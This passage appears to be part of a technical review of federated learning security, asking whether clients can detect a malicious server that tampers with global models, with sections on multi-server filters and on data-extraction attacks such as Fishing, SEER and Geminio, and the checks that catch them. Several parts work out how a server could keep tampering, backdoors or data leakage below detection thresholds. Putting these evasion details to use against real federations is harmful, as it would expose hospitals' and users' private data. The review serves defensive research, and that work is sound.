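Google also seems to have moved toward this view. Xu and Zhang called the Gboard server "trusted" in 2025, but Daly and colleagues called it "untrusted" in 2026 when they described its replacement. The threat of a malicious server was not the only reason to switch to attested hardware, because the new system was also faster. It collected 17.8 million uploads for the Japanese model in about six days, whereas the old one had used data from 8.5 million phones in 38 days.

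Large operators have a reputation to protect, which is a good reason to doubt that they would cheat, but reputation deters cheating only if someone is likely to notice it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* raised the possibility of a "trusted-but-verified" server, which would be free to cheat but very likely to get caught. The argument that these attacks are impractical because they are detectable also assumes that someone is likely to notice them. Guo and colleagues recommend that clients check each model they receive, but the clients in *No More Guessing* apply whatever parameters arrive without checking them. If most clients do the same, an easily detectable attack can still succeed.

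Overestimating the risk can also do harm. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might expose sensitive information, and the project did not continue. The pilot used tables of patient data, so Valadi and colleagues' experiments on images can't show whether the regulator was right.

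Assuming a malicious server is probably more useful for a hospital consortium than for a phone keyboard. A dishonest company that writes the keyboard app could directly collect what people type, without hiding an attack in a model. Tampering with the model makes more sense for someone who can reach the server but not the clients' software, such as an intruder, a few employees or an outside firm that runs the server for several hospitals. Hospitals are also better able to test what they receive, since they can run their own software, keep every global model and hold back records for checking.

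## Can a client predict the next global model well enough to notice tampering?

FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones, and a client can try something similar with the server. If its data resemble the other clients', its own update points in roughly the same direction as the average update. The client can then use the model it has just trained as a forecast of the next global model and measure how far the model it receives is from that forecast.

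*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) presents a test of this kind. Its method, LiuBei, spreads the server's job over several machines, some of which may be malicious. Each client downloads a model from one of them and checks it before using it.

### Two filters for one model

Every LiuBei client sends its gradient to all the servers. Each server combines the gradients with a robust rule called minimum-diameter averaging. If $f$ of the $n$ clients may be malicious, the rule averages the $n-f$ gradients that lie closest together.

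1. It takes a step from the current model with its own gradient $g_t$, which gives the forecast $\tilde w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta g_t$.
2. It downloads a model $w_{t+1}$ from one server, taking the servers in turn from step to step.
3. It computes its gradient $g_{t+1}$ at the downloaded model and applies two filters.
4. If the model fails either filter, the client discards it and asks the next server.

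A client sends no gradient for a model it rejects, so the check happens early enough to prevent harm to both the client and the training.

The Lipschitz filter checks whether the client's gradient has changed more than it should. It takes its name from the Lipschitz coefficient, a limit on how fast a function can change. The client computes

$$k = \frac{\lVert g_{t+1} - g_t \rVert}{\lVert \tilde w_{t+1} - w_t \rVert}$$

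and compares $k$ with the values from all earlier steps. With $n_s$ servers, of which $f_s$ may be malicious, the model passes if $k$ is no higher than the lowest $(n_s - f_s)/n_s$ of them. With four servers and one malicious, that is the 75th percentile.

In the three-client example, client A has an average of 14, so at a global value of 10 its gradient is −4 and its forecast after one step is 12. An honest server that averages the three single steps sends 10.5. A's gradient at that value is −3.5, so $k$ is 0.5/2 = 0.25. If the server sends 24.25 instead, A's gradient is 10.25 and $k$ is about 7.1.

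A server could still find a model far from the right one at which the client's gradient looks normal. The models filter therefore limits the distance between the forecast and the received model:

$$\lVert \tilde w_{t+1} - w_{t+1} \rVert < \eta \lVert g \rVert \left( \frac{(3T+2)(n-f)}{4f} + 2\,\big((t-1) \bmod T\big) \right)$$

The servers work separately for $T$ steps, then exchange models to bring those models closer together. The values $\eta$ and $g$ appear to be the learning rate and gradient at the last exchange. Most of the limit allows for honest servers drifting apart, which happens because a malicious client can send them different gradients. A smaller part allows for the difference between the client's gradient and the combined one. This filter alone isn't enough either, because a model can be close to the forecast and still move in the wrong direction.

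The limit is very loose. El Mhamdi and colleagues used 20 clients, up to 8 of them malicious, and their largest permitted $T$ was 333. With those numbers, the filter accepts a model up to 375 of the client's own steps from the forecast just after an exchange, and up to about 1,040 steps away just before the next one. Without the drift allowance, the limit would be three quarters of a step.

### What LiuBei needs and what it costs

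LiuBei needs at least $3f_s + 1$ servers to tolerate $f_s$ malicious ones. Of every $3f_s + 1$ models, the Lipschitz filter accepts about $2f_s + 1$. Even if these include all $f_s$ malicious models, most are honest, so training still progresses.

The method also assumes that the clients' data are IID, that all machines start from the same parameters, and that the network is synchronous, so every honest machine responds within a known time. Synchrony lets a client assume that every honest server received its gradient. IID data make that gradient a reasonable estimate of the other clients' gradients. Clients take one step per round, rather than several as in FedAvg.

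El Mhamdi and colleagues tested LiuBei on colour photographs with four servers, one of them malicious. The malicious server multiplied the model by a negative number, set a random 10% of the parameters to zero, replaced every parameter with a random value, or multiplied every parameter by 1.035. Training reached the same accuracy as without an attack. Some altered models passed one filter, but none passed both.

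In a run without tampering, the filters rejected at most 1% of honest models. A threshold at the 75th percentile should reject about a quarter of them if the coefficients keep the same distribution, but the coefficients probably fell as training went on, so new ones were usually below the old ones. In LiuBei, a false alarm requires one extra download and one extra gradient computation, so a higher rate would mainly slow training down.

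Compared with ordinary training, LiuBei lost about 5% in accuracy and converged about 24% more slowly. El Mhamdi and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the robust rule for combining gradients, not to the filters.

The tests are weak evidence of what a careful attacker could do, because none of the four attacks tried to stay just inside the thresholds, as the better attacks on client filters do. The guarantee and the limit in the models filter also both depend on honest gradients varying little compared with their length. El Mhamdi and colleagues found that this condition often fails in practice. With five malicious clients, it failed even when each client used 256 images per step. When 8 of the 20 clients made small coordinated shifts, accuracy fell from 67% to around 40%.

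### Comparing several servers

LiuBei is a faster successor to GuanYu, which *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) now describes as part of a larger method. In GuanYu, a client compares the servers directly by downloading models from most of them and taking the median of each parameter. If three honest servers send 10.74, 10.75 and 10.76 for a parameter and a malicious one sends 24.25, the median is 10.755.

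GuanYu makes no assumption about network delays, so a client can't tell a slow server from a malicious one that stays silent. The client must therefore proceed after $n_s - f_s$ replies. The median is safe only with at least $2f_s + 2$ replies, so GuanYu needs at least $3f_s + 2$ servers. It also needs three rounds of communication per step instead of the usual two, and LiuBei's throughput was about 70% higher.

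In June 2020 the group merged the two papers, announced that it would retract the separate LiuBei preprint, and named the combined method ByzSGD. The merged paper keeps the filters for synchronous networks but requires $3f_s + 2$ servers.

*Fed-MS* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) later brought the idea to FedAvg. It considers servers at the edge of a network, often outdoors, where attackers can reach them more easily than machines in a data centre. Each client trains for several steps and uploads its model to one randomly chosen server. Every server averages the models it receives and sends the result to all clients, who take a trimmed mean of the servers' results. The method requires malicious servers to be a minority.

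On colour photographs, four kinds of server attack reduced plain FedAvg to 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. Fed-MS reached about 70% to 76% after 60 rounds, although the paper's abstract gives "at least 76%".

Having each client upload to only one of several servers saves communication but makes a malicious server's tampering harder to detect. If 100 clients spread themselves over ten servers, each server averages about ten updates instead of 100. Its sampling error is then about three times as large, and a malicious server can deviate by that much without being noticed.

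If all the servers work from the same updates, the honest ones get identical results and no statistical test is needed. In one version of *Fantastyc* (2024), a blockchain-based design, the servers write their results to a shared ledger, and a client accepts a model once $f_s + 1$ servers have voted for it. Since at most $f_s$ servers are assumed to be dishonest, at least one of those votes comes from an honest server.

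| Method | How a client gets its model | Servers needed | To tolerate one malicious server |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuanYu, ByzSGD | Median of several servers' models | $3f_s + 2$ | 5 |
| LiuBei | Two filters on one server's model | $3f_s + 1$ | 4 |
| Fed-MS | Trimmed mean of all servers' models | $2f_s + 1$ | 3 |
| Fantastyc with voting | A model with $f_s + 1$ votes | $3f_s + 1$ | 4 |

All four give a client several values to compare and an honest majority among the senders, both of which it lacks in an ordinary federation. A federation without a server does the same, since each client receives its neighbours' models. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues combine comparisons between neighbours with checks on how models change over time.

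Using several servers adds little protection if one company runs them all, because the same insider could alter every copy. Four hospitals could each run one, which would be enough for LiuBei to tolerate a single bad server, though their data would hardly be IID. Replication can also weaken privacy. In LiuBei, every server receives every client's gradient, so each hospital would reveal its gradients to three other institutions instead of one operator.

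Having more than one server doesn't by itself protect against a malicious one. *DP2Guard* (2025) splits the aggregation between two servers to hide the clients' updates, but assumes both follow the protocol and don't collude.

### With one server, the condition allows no dishonest one

An ordinary federation has one server. Putting $n_s = 1$ into LiuBei's condition gives

$$1 \geq 3f_s + 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f_s \leq 0$$

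so the guarantee holds only if the single server is honest, which is what the client wanted to find out. The condition for the median or the trimmed mean gives nothing better.

The filters also have practical weaknesses. With $f_s = 0$, the Lipschitz threshold becomes the largest coefficient the client has ever seen. All of those coefficients came from the server under suspicion, which could raise the threshold gradually. A client that rejects a model also has no other source for one. For designs such as its own, Nayak recommends adding secure aggregation or verifiable computation to protect against an actively malicious server.

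But the forecast itself needs only one client and one model. With a single server, there is also no drift between servers, so the limit on the distance can be much tighter than in LiuBei.

### What one client can work out alone

In an idealised case, 100 equally weighted clients train a model with a million parameters, and the server uses plain averaging. All clients take part, their data are IID, and each update is a shared part $\mu$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every parameter. Client 1's update is $\Delta_1 = \mu + \varepsilon_1$.

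When the next global model arrives, client 1 subtracts its own update from the change in the model. This gap equals the new global model minus the local model that the client sent. If the server is honest, the shared part cancels:

$$(w_{t+1} - w_t) - \Delta_1 = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100} \varepsilon_k - \varepsilon_1$$

The gap in each parameter has a variance of $1 - 1/100 = 0.99$, so its squared length over a million parameters averages 990,000, with a standard deviation of $0.99\sqrt{2 \times 10^6}$, or about 1,400. The noise is large, but its squared length varies by only about 0.14% because it is the sum of a million terms.

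If the server adds a shift of length $s$ to the model, the squared gap grows by about $s^2$. If the client sets its threshold three standard deviations above the average, an honest server sets off a false alarm about once in 740 rounds. A shift of length 65 adds 4,225 to the squared gap, or about three standard deviations, so the client would flag it about half the time. It would flag a shift of length 81 about 95% of the time.

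The honest average of 100 updates differs from $\mu$ by a sampling error of length $\sqrt{10^6/100} = 100$, so the client could use this test to notice tampering smaller than that error.

However, the client has to know how the server computes the global model. If an honest server took the median of each parameter instead of the average, the expected squared gap would be about 995,500, almost four standard deviations too high, and the client would raise a false alarm. If only 50 clients took part, the expected squared gap would be 980,000, about seven standard deviations too low. The client would also have to account for any noise the server adds for differential privacy.

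### When the noise changes

The client must also know the noise level very precisely. If it estimates the level from earlier rounds and the noise in its own updates then grows by 5%, the squared gap grows by about 10%, or 99,000, without any tampering. A client that allows for such drift must accept any shift of length up to $\sqrt{99{,}000}$, or about 315. Even a 1% drift would hide a shift of length 140.

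A length of 315 is more than three times the honest sampling error, and a server can do serious harm within it. Suppose the shared part $\mu$ has a length of 100. The honest change in the global model, including the sampling error, is then about 141 long. A server that reversed this change would undo the round's progress and put the model 283 away from the honest one. The client wouldn't notice, because 283 is below 315.

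Backdoors could fit within the same margin. In Baruch and colleagues' tests, malicious clients planted backdoors without moving any parameter by more than a fifth of a standard deviation. In a model with a million parameters, such a shift has a length of at most 200 standard deviations, and a server can apply it in full.

The client can reduce the problem by measuring its noise each round. It could train separately on two halves of its data and compare the results, which would differ mainly by sampling noise. This requires extra training, and it doesn't help with lasting differences between the client's data and everyone else's.

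### Unusual data and a steady offset

With non-IID data, the gap between a client's update and the global model's movement contains a lasting offset as well as noise. In the three-client example, client C's honest update is −3 while the global model moves by +0.75, so the gap is 3.75. In the next round, C's update is −3.5625 and the model moves by +0.1875, so the gap is again 3.75. An honest server always produces this gap because C's average stays 5 below the true average and two steps cover three quarters of the distance to either one. If C remembers the gap, it can predict the next global model exactly, despite its unusual data.

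Real models are less regular. If each client takes one step on all its data, and $H_1$ and $\bar H$ are the curvatures of client 1's loss and of the average loss, the gap changes between rounds by approximately

$$\eta\,(H_1 - \bar H)(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

This is the client-side counterpart of FLDetector's prediction error, and it grows and shrinks for the same reasons. When the noise is independent from round to round, subtracting the previous gap also doubles the variance, which in the idealised case raises the smallest detectable shift from 65 to about 92.

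A server's tampering becomes part of the offset if the server tampers in the same way from the start. For example, if it adds 1 to the global value in every round, C's gap is 4.75 each time, which looks just as regular as 3.75. Training then settles at about 12.33 instead of 11.

### Missed rounds

The shared part cancels only if the client took part in the latest round. Suppose the client misses ten rounds in the idealised case, and the shared part has length 100 and the same direction in every round. Honest training then moves the model by another 1,000, plus sampling error, and the squared gap rises from 990,000 to about 2.1 million. To detect tampering, the client would have to predict that movement from an old model and its own data. If it allowed for a 10% error in the distance moved, a malicious server could hide a shift of more than 400.

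Most phones can't use this test because they take part only occasionally. A hospital that takes part in every round avoids this problem, unless the server leaves it out on purpose.

### A server that knows the client's update

Without secure aggregation, the server can calculate the client's gap itself and design the shift around it. In the idealised case the gap is about 995 long. Suppose the server wants to add a harmful shift of length 300 at right angles to it. If it also moves the model 46 towards the client's own local model, the new gap has a length of

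$$\sqrt{(995 - 46)^2 + 300^2} \approx 995$$

and the client measures exactly what it expected. No precision about the noise helps here. Secure aggregation does, because the server then no longer knows which way to move.

The server can't fool all 100 clients like this with a single model, so it would have to send different models to different clients. The clients' gaps add up to zero, so moving the model towards some clients moves it away from others, and the average squared gap rises by the square of the shift.

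### Changes to a few parameters

A client that measures only the total distance would miss a large change to a single parameter, but checking each parameter separately catches it easily. Among a million honest gaps, the largest is usually about 5, and a threshold of about 6 keeps false alarms as rare as before.

A server can avoid both checks by changing a moderate number of parameters by a moderate amount. If it moves 100 parameters by 3 each, the shift has a length of only 30 and probably no single parameter crosses the threshold, yet each change is thirty times the sampling error of the average. Counting the parameters with large gaps doesn't help much. Without tampering, about 2,700 parameters would lie more than three standard deviations out, with a normal variation of about 52, and tampering would add only about 50.

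The same change would be obvious to a client that knew which 100 parameters to watch. Without tampering, their squared gaps should add up to 99, give or take 14, and the tampering adds 900. A client may know which parameters to watch when the attack's purpose determines which ones must change, as can happen when the server wants to extract data.

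## Can a client recognise a model altered to extract its data?

To extract training data, a server has to make the client's update reveal individual examples. Only certain changes to the model do this, which narrows down what a client has to check before it sends its update.

### How an update can reveal an example

Extraction is easiest from a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives all the inputs. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the results and a number called the bias. If the total is positive, the neuron outputs it. Otherwise it outputs zero, and the example contributes nothing to the neuron's gradient. When an example $x$ activates the neuron, the gradient for its weights is $c\,x$ and the gradient for its bias is $c$, where $c$ depends on the model's error. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives $x$ exactly.

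Averaging over a batch normally prevents this. Suppose a neuron responds to two patients aged 70 and 40, with $c$ equal to 0.2 and 0.6. The division gives (0.2 × 70 + 0.6 × 40)/0.8 = 47.5, which is neither patient's age. A malicious server therefore alters the model so that it can recover individual examples. Researchers have found several ways to do this, which leave different traces.

### Traces in the parameters

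The crudest way to alter the model is to add a fully connected layer at the start of the network, where it receives the raw data. Clients know the agreed architecture, so they can easily notice an extra layer. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, point out that the usual software for loading a model either reports an error when it meets an unexpected layer or ignores it. The attack then fails even if the client takes no precautions.

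Image networks usually place their fully connected layers after convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image to pick out features. A server can set these filters to pass the image through unchanged, but Garov and colleagues note that this means altering about 98% of the weights in ResNet18, a common image classifier. Their check takes the absolute values of the entries in each first-layer filter and divides the largest by the sum of the others. A pass-through filter has a single non-zero entry, so its ratio is infinite, while every ordinary network they measured stayed below 0.3. They expect that adding random noise to hide the filters would spoil the copies of the image.

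Two newer attacks keep the architecture and concentrate on the existing fully connected layers. Scale-MIA gives every neuron in a layer the same weights but a different bias, so that the set of neurons an example activates identifies it. The paired-weight attack makes every second neuron a negative multiple of the one before, so that at most one of each pair responds. Carletti and colleagues noticed that both attacks turn neurons into near copies of each other, whereas ordinary training leads neurons to respond to different things. Their first test computes three numbers for each fully connected layer with $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs:

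$$D = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \lVert W_i - W_j \rVert, \qquad R = \frac{\operatorname{rank}(W)}{\min(n, d)}, \qquad H = -\sum_b p_b \log_2 p_b$$

$W_i$ holds the weights of neuron $i$, so $D$ is the average distance between two neurons. $R$ falls below 1 when some neurons are combinations of others. $H$ is the entropy of the weights after the client sorts them into bins, where $p_b$ is the share in bin $b$. It is low when a layer uses few distinct values. A fourth check flags biases that are in perfect order or evenly spaced. With the standard settings, the client refuses to train if $D$ is below 0.001, $R$ is below 0.8, $H$ is below 3, or the fourth check flags the biases.

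When all neurons are identical, $D$ is 0 and $R$ is $1/\min(n,d)$, so Scale-MIA fails the checks by a wide margin. The paired-weight attack makes half the neurons redundant, which gives $R = 0.5$ in a layer with no more neurons than inputs, well below the 0.8 threshold. But Carletti and colleagues also propose conservative settings to reduce false alarms, under which only values below 0.5 count as suspicious. By the formula, the rank check would then just miss this attack, and the client would depend on the other checks. Their detailed results for the conservative settings concern Scale-MIA. A client that wants fewer false alarms could set the rank threshold slightly above 0.5 so that it still catches the paired-weight attack.

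The bias check as published would flag every unaltered model whose last layer has only two outputs. If a hospital's model has the outputs "benefits from radiation" and "does not benefit", for example, its last layer has two biases with one gap between them, and a single gap always counts as evenly spaced. Carletti and colleagues tested image collections with ten or more classes, where this can't happen.

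### One example that dominates the gradient

Another approach, called Fishing, alters the last layer so that the gradients of all but one example nearly vanish. The batch average is then almost the gradient of that one example, and the server can reconstruct the example as if the client had trained on it alone.

Garov and colleagues designed a test for this, the disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio (D-SNR). The client computes the gradient of each example separately. In each layer, it divides the length of the longest gradient by the sum of the lengths of the others, and it keeps the highest result:

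$$\text{D-SNR} = \max_{W} \; \frac{\max_i \lVert g_i(W) \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert g_i(W) \rVert - \max_i \lVert g_i(W) \rVert}$$

Here $g_i(W)$ is the gradient of example $i$ for the weights $W$ of one layer, and the ratio is the length of the longest gradient divided by the sum of the other lengths. If four examples have gradients of length 2, 3, 2 and 1, the ratio is 3/(2 + 2 + 1) = 0.6. If an altered model shrinks all but the longest to 0.01 or 0.02, the ratio rises to about 75. Wang and Li treat values above 1 as malicious. When all gradients have equal length, the ratio is $1/(B-1)$ for a batch of $B$ examples, or about 0.016 for a batch of 64, so larger batches leave more room between normal and suspicious values.

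A high D-SNR doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. Suppose an honest model has learned 63 of the 64 examples in a batch so well that each of their gradients has length 0.01, but has failed to learn the last one, whose gradient has length 5. The D-SNR is 5/0.63, or about 8. Garov and colleagues found that honest networks occasionally score this high, for instance when they overfit, and they consider it desirable to flag these cases because the update would still expose an example. D-SNR measures how vulnerable an update is, so a client can use it to decide whether to send the update, but it is weak evidence that the server tampered with the model.

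To test whether an attacker could stay below the threshold, they ran Fishing at four strengths on 100 batches of 128 colour photographs. They counted how often the server obtained a good copy of a photograph, and how often it did so without triggering either D-SNR or the filter check. The table also includes LOKI, which adds layers to the model, and their own attack, SEER.

| Attack | Good copy | Good copy and no alarm |
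|---|---|---|
| Fishing, strength 400 | 77% | 4% |
| Fishing, strength 100 | 63% | 8% |
| Fishing, strength 50 | 52% | 4% |
| Fishing, strength 12.5 | 8% | 1% |
| LOKI | 100% | 0% |
| SEER | 90% | 90% |

Weakening the Fishing attack made it harder to notice, but mainly because the weakened attack failed. This is unusually good evidence in favour of a client test, because the attacker was trying to avoid detection.

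D-SNR can miss an altered model. Wang and Li computed it for an attack that adds a layer of near-identical neurons and got values close to 0, although the pattern in the weights was obvious on inspection. That attack isolates many examples at once, each at its own neuron, so no single example dominates the layer. A client therefore needs both the gradient test and the weight test.

### Models trained to leak

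SEER avoids both tests because it learns its changes to the model instead of using hand-designed ones. The server trains the global model and a secret decoder together on its own data. The decoder's first part is a linear map, so applying it to the averaged gradient gives the same result as applying it to each example's gradient and then averaging. Training pushes the mapped gradients towards zero for every image except one with a chosen property, such as the brightest in the batch. The decoder's second part turns what remains into a copy of that image.

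The other images cancel out only after the server applies its map, so the gradients look evenly mixed to the client. Garov and colleagues found that the D-SNR of these models was indistinguishable from that of ordinary ones. The server also doesn't need data like the client's. After training on everyday colour photographs, SEER recovered a good copy of an image from 98% of batches of skin-lesion images. Training an altered model took less than seven days on one high-end processor for small photographs and 14 days for larger ones, which almost anyone who runs a server could afford.

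Geminio, published in 2025, lets a malicious server use ordinary language to describe the images it wants, such as "human faces". A model that links text and images scores how well each of the server's own images fits the description. The server then trains the global model to have a high loss on matching images and a low loss on the rest, so matching images supply most of the client's gradient. D-SNR may miss this when several images in a batch match, because no single image dominates the gradient.

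Both attacks have a weakness in how the model behaves. SEER's training minimises the error of the copies and the mapped gradients of the unwanted images, neither of which trains the model to classify correctly. Geminio deliberately makes the model worse on some images. Carletti and colleagues sent such models to clients at round 150 of a training run, and accuracy on the clients' own data collapsed.

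### Comparing the new model with the last one

Carletti and colleagues turned this into two further tests, which compare the received model with the one that the client itself trained in the last round it took part in. The client computes the loss of every local example under both models and checks four conditions, with these standard thresholds:

1. The largest loss is above 10 and more than ten times the largest loss under the old model.
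2. More than 10% of examples have a loss over three standard deviations above the old model's average.
3. The 95th percentile of the losses is more than three times as high as before.
4. The standard deviation divided by the mean is more than 1.5 times as high as before.

The client doesn't train if at least two conditions hold. Suppose the old model's losses average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4, a 95th percentile of 1.3 and a maximum of 2. The new model's losses average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.5, a 95th percentile of 5.5 and a maximum of 8. The first and fourth conditions don't hold, but the client still raises an alarm because most losses are now above 0.5 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.7 and the 95th percentile is 4.2 times as high.

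The other test compares the lengths of the examples' gradients under the two models, because SEER makes them unusually short. It raises an alarm if at least two of three conditions hold: the average length has fallen by more than half, the standard deviation has fallen by more than a fifth, and the average is below a tenth of its old value. A fall of more than nine tenths in the average is enough by itself, because it meets the first and third conditions.

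Carletti and colleagues compare two models' losses on the same examples. A hospital with difficult cases has high losses under both, so much of the noise cancels. Garov and colleagues had argued that a client couldn't expose SEER by tracking its loss, partly because of this noise and partly because one altered round is enough for the attack.

The experiments used five image collections, non-IID data and either 10 or 100 clients. The server was honest except in a few rounds, when it sent altered models to chosen victims. Carletti and colleagues ran all three tests with the standard thresholds and found a true positive rate of 100% in all 22 combinations of attack, data and number of clients, each averaged over ten runs.

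The false positive rates varied much more. With 100 clients, they never exceeded 0.9%. With 10 clients, they were at most 0.1% in eight of eleven settings, but 7.3%, 24.3% and 33.9% in the other three. The loss test caused most of the false alarms in the two worst cases. The conservative thresholds reduced the false positive rates in those two cases to 3.7% and 4.1%, while the true positive rate stayed close to 100%.

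A hospital would find it hard to predict its own rate from these figures. The 7.3% and 33.9% come from runs with the same photographs, network, number of clients and number of rounds. The runs differ in which attack the server used in its few malicious rounds, which shouldn't affect a rate measured on honest rounds. But Carletti and colleagues copied the training algorithm from each attack's original paper, which may explain the difference. IID data don't guarantee a low rate, since one IID setting with 10 clients reached 22.8% over three runs.

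Part of the problem may be that the client compares the new global model with its own last local model, which fits its data closely, while an honest global model has to fit every client's data. In the three-client example, client C ended the first round with a local model of 7 and a loss of 0.5. An honest server then sends 10.75, which gives C a loss of about 11.3, more than 22 times as high. If C compared 10.75 with the previous global model of 10 instead, the loss would rise only from 8 to 11.3, which is well within the limits. Carletti and colleagues did not report this variant, but a client would only need to store a different copy to use it.

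They also tested clients that miss rounds. With 30% of clients picked each time, the area under the curve, which is the chance that a test ranks a random altered model as more suspicious than a random honest one, was between 0.989 and 0.999 for SEER and Geminio. A client picked at that rate takes part about every third round, but the Gboard phones described earlier took part at least 561 rounds apart. A client with no earlier model compares the first one it receives with a randomly initialised network, and an honest model late in training will differ greatly from that. The tests therefore suit hospitals much better than phones.

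The tests take little computing time. On ResNet18 with 64 local images, the weight test took 0.2 seconds, the loss test 1.4 seconds and the gradient test 10.5 seconds.

### Watching the first few training steps

Wang and Li instead look for abrupt changes during training. A model that the server has tuned for extraction isn't suited to the client's task, so honest training should change it abruptly. Before normal training, the client takes five training steps on 128 of its own examples and records the mean, standard deviation and largest absolute value of the parameters in the layers that attacks usually target. For batch normalisation layers, which rescale each value using the average and spread of the whole batch, it records the outputs. After each step, it computes a z-score for each recorded value, using the mean and standard deviation from the earlier steps. If any score exceeds a threshold,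 the client skips the round. This takes less than a second.

The ceiling of $\sqrt{n-1}$ on z-scores doesn't apply here, because the standard deviation comes from the earlier steps alone. Those steps are nearly identical, so a small change can give a large score. If a layer's mean is 1.0000, 1.0001, 1.0000 and 1.0001 in four steps and 1.01 in the fifth, a change of about 1% gives a z-score of 199. Scores in the thousands are therefore possible without any tampering.

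Wang and Li found such scores. Over many rounds of ordinary training, the highest score for an honest ResNet18 fluctuated but stayed below 4,000. They then tested Fishing after a single warm-up step. The score for the mean of the biases in the first and last fully connected layers was $9.75 \times 10^{10}$, about 24 million times the honest peak. The score for the standard deviation of the weights in the same layers was only 2,160, which an honest model can exceed.

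The test would therefore catch this attack, but only through some of its measures. Wang and Li say that an honest model's scores stay close to zero in the first four steps, so setting a threshold for each step might better distinguish honest models from altered ones. They do not state their threshold or report true or false positive rates. The honest model was also trained on one central dataset, so the results don't show how high the scores go when a client with unusual data starts training a global model.

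Fishing is also easy to detect, since D-SNR rose from 0.03 to infinity for the same attack. Wang and Li added the batch normalisation measure for SEER, but give no result for it. Their test is quick enough for a phone and needs no earlier model, which is an advantage over Carletti and colleagues' comparisons, but there is much less evidence that it works.

### What an alarm is worth

If a server attacks a client once in 200 rounds and the test always detects the attack, the share of alarms that are real depends on the false positive rate.

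| False positive rate | Expected false alarms in 199 honest rounds | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 33.9% | 67 | 1.5% |
| 7.3% | 15 | 6% |
| 4.1% | 8 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 83% |

In the worst of Carletti and colleagues' settings, a client would have to look through 68 alarms to find the real one. The conservative thresholds reduce this to about nine.

Even the last row is optimistic, because it assumes that the server is certain to attack. If only one server in a hundred ever does, the share of alarms that are real falls from 83% to about 5% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An alarm is then a reason to investigate, but it is far from enough evidence to accuse an operator.

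A client needs less certainty to skip a round than to raise a complaint. A hospital with a false positive rate of 4.1% would miss about eight honest rounds in 200 and lose little. At 33.9% it would miss about a third of them, and four hospitals with that rate would all take part in only 19% of honest rounds if their false alarms were independent. The clients with the most false alarms would probably be those with unusual data, and the model would learn less from them. A client could sensibly use a sensitive threshold for withholding its update and a much stricter one for raising a complaint.

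In Carletti and colleagues' weight test, a client that raises an alarm stops training and notifies the server. A malicious server then learns that its alteration was noticeable and can try a subtler one on the next client. A client that stops without notifying the server reveals less, because phones and hospitals drop out of rounds for many innocent reasons.

### Can an attack be both effective and stealthy?

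Garov and colleagues claim that SEER, an extraction attack, is both effective and hard to detect. Wang and Li claim that no extraction attack can be both, at least in realistic federations. They accept that SEER leaves no obvious pattern in the parameters or gradients, but argue that it depends on conditions that real systems rarely meet.

One condition is batch normalisation. Without it, the model processes each image independently, so the server has to choose a fixed property, such as brightness above a certain level, and hope that exactly one image in the batch has it. If each of $B$ images has the property with probability $1/B$, the chance of exactly one is

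$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{B}\right)^{B-1}$$

which is 37% for a batch of 128 and approaches $1/e$, also about 37%, for larger ones. Batch normalisation makes the processing of each image depend on the others, so the model can single out the brightest image in any batch. This is how SEER succeeds more than 90% of the time. Wang and Li note that many modern networks use other kinds of normalisation, and that batch normalisation often works badly in federated learning anyway.

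The conclusion that the attack becomes ineffective is stronger than the argument supports. By the paper's formula, a server could still isolate an image in more than a third of batches, which would be a serious leak for a hospital. The paper also doesn't test SEER on a network without batch normalisation, so the attack's success rate there could be well below 37%.

The other condition is that the client takes a single training step. In FedAvg, clients take many, and each step moves the model away from the parameters the server tuned for its decoder. Wang and Li report that SEER degrades significantly after five steps. This is probably the stronger objection, because Garov and colleagues designed SEER for clients that send the gradient of one batch. But it doesn't apply to every attack. In *ARES*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recovered skin-lesion images from clients that trained for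 several local epochs with batches of eight.

Carletti and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against SEER's stealth, since they detected every instance of it, including versions that targeted three different image properties. Their result is compatible with that of Garov and colleagues, who considered tests that examine one model by itself. SEER evades those tests, but a client can detect it by comparing the model's behaviour with that of an earlier one.

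Whether these tests are enough depends on how the attacker responds. Of the tests described here, only D-SNR and the filter check have been tried against an attacker who knew about them. They detected weakened versions of Fishing but missed SEER, which was designed on the assumption that clients would inspect the model. Wang and Li didn't test an attacker who adapted to the warm-up. Carletti and colleagues ran every attack with its original code and settings, all of which predate their tests.

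A true positive rate of 100% against such attacks therefore shows how visible they are when nobody tries to hide their effect on the loss. Similarly, in tests on client updates, Krum stopped McGaughey and colleagues' simple backdoor but not the adaptive one. Carletti and colleagues acknowledge that future attackers will have to keep the model's behaviour consistent with earlier rounds. That would constrain attackers, because the same parameters would have to both classify well and leak data. Nobody has yet measured how much data such a model would still leak.

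### Attacks published in 2026

The newer attacks mostly produce better copies and do little to avoid detection. *No More Guessing* attacks networks that begin with a fully connected layer, which are common for tables of records. It recovered all 2,048 records of one client in 11 rounds, and the server could verify that each copy was exact. The attack gives all the neurons in the first layer the same weights, and in its first round it spaces their biases evenly. Carletti and colleagues' weight test should flag both patterns immediately, although nobody has tried it on this attack. The attack also needs several rounds, which gives the client more chances to detect it. A check that caught each altered model only 30% of the time would miss all 11 in about 2% of cases.

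ARES needs one round and no change to the architecture. Gong and colleagues tested it on five image collections, and even for batches of 256 its copies of the images averaged at least 33 on a standard scale of image similarity. Garov and colleagues count anything above 19 on that scale as good. Gong and colleagues tested ARES against five defences, including differential privacy and secure aggregation, but not against any client test. ARES also relies on a layer of identical neurons, so the weight test should apply to it. In image networks it uses pass-through filters from the second convolutional layer onwards, but Garov and colleagues measured only the first layer, so a client should run the filter check on every layer.

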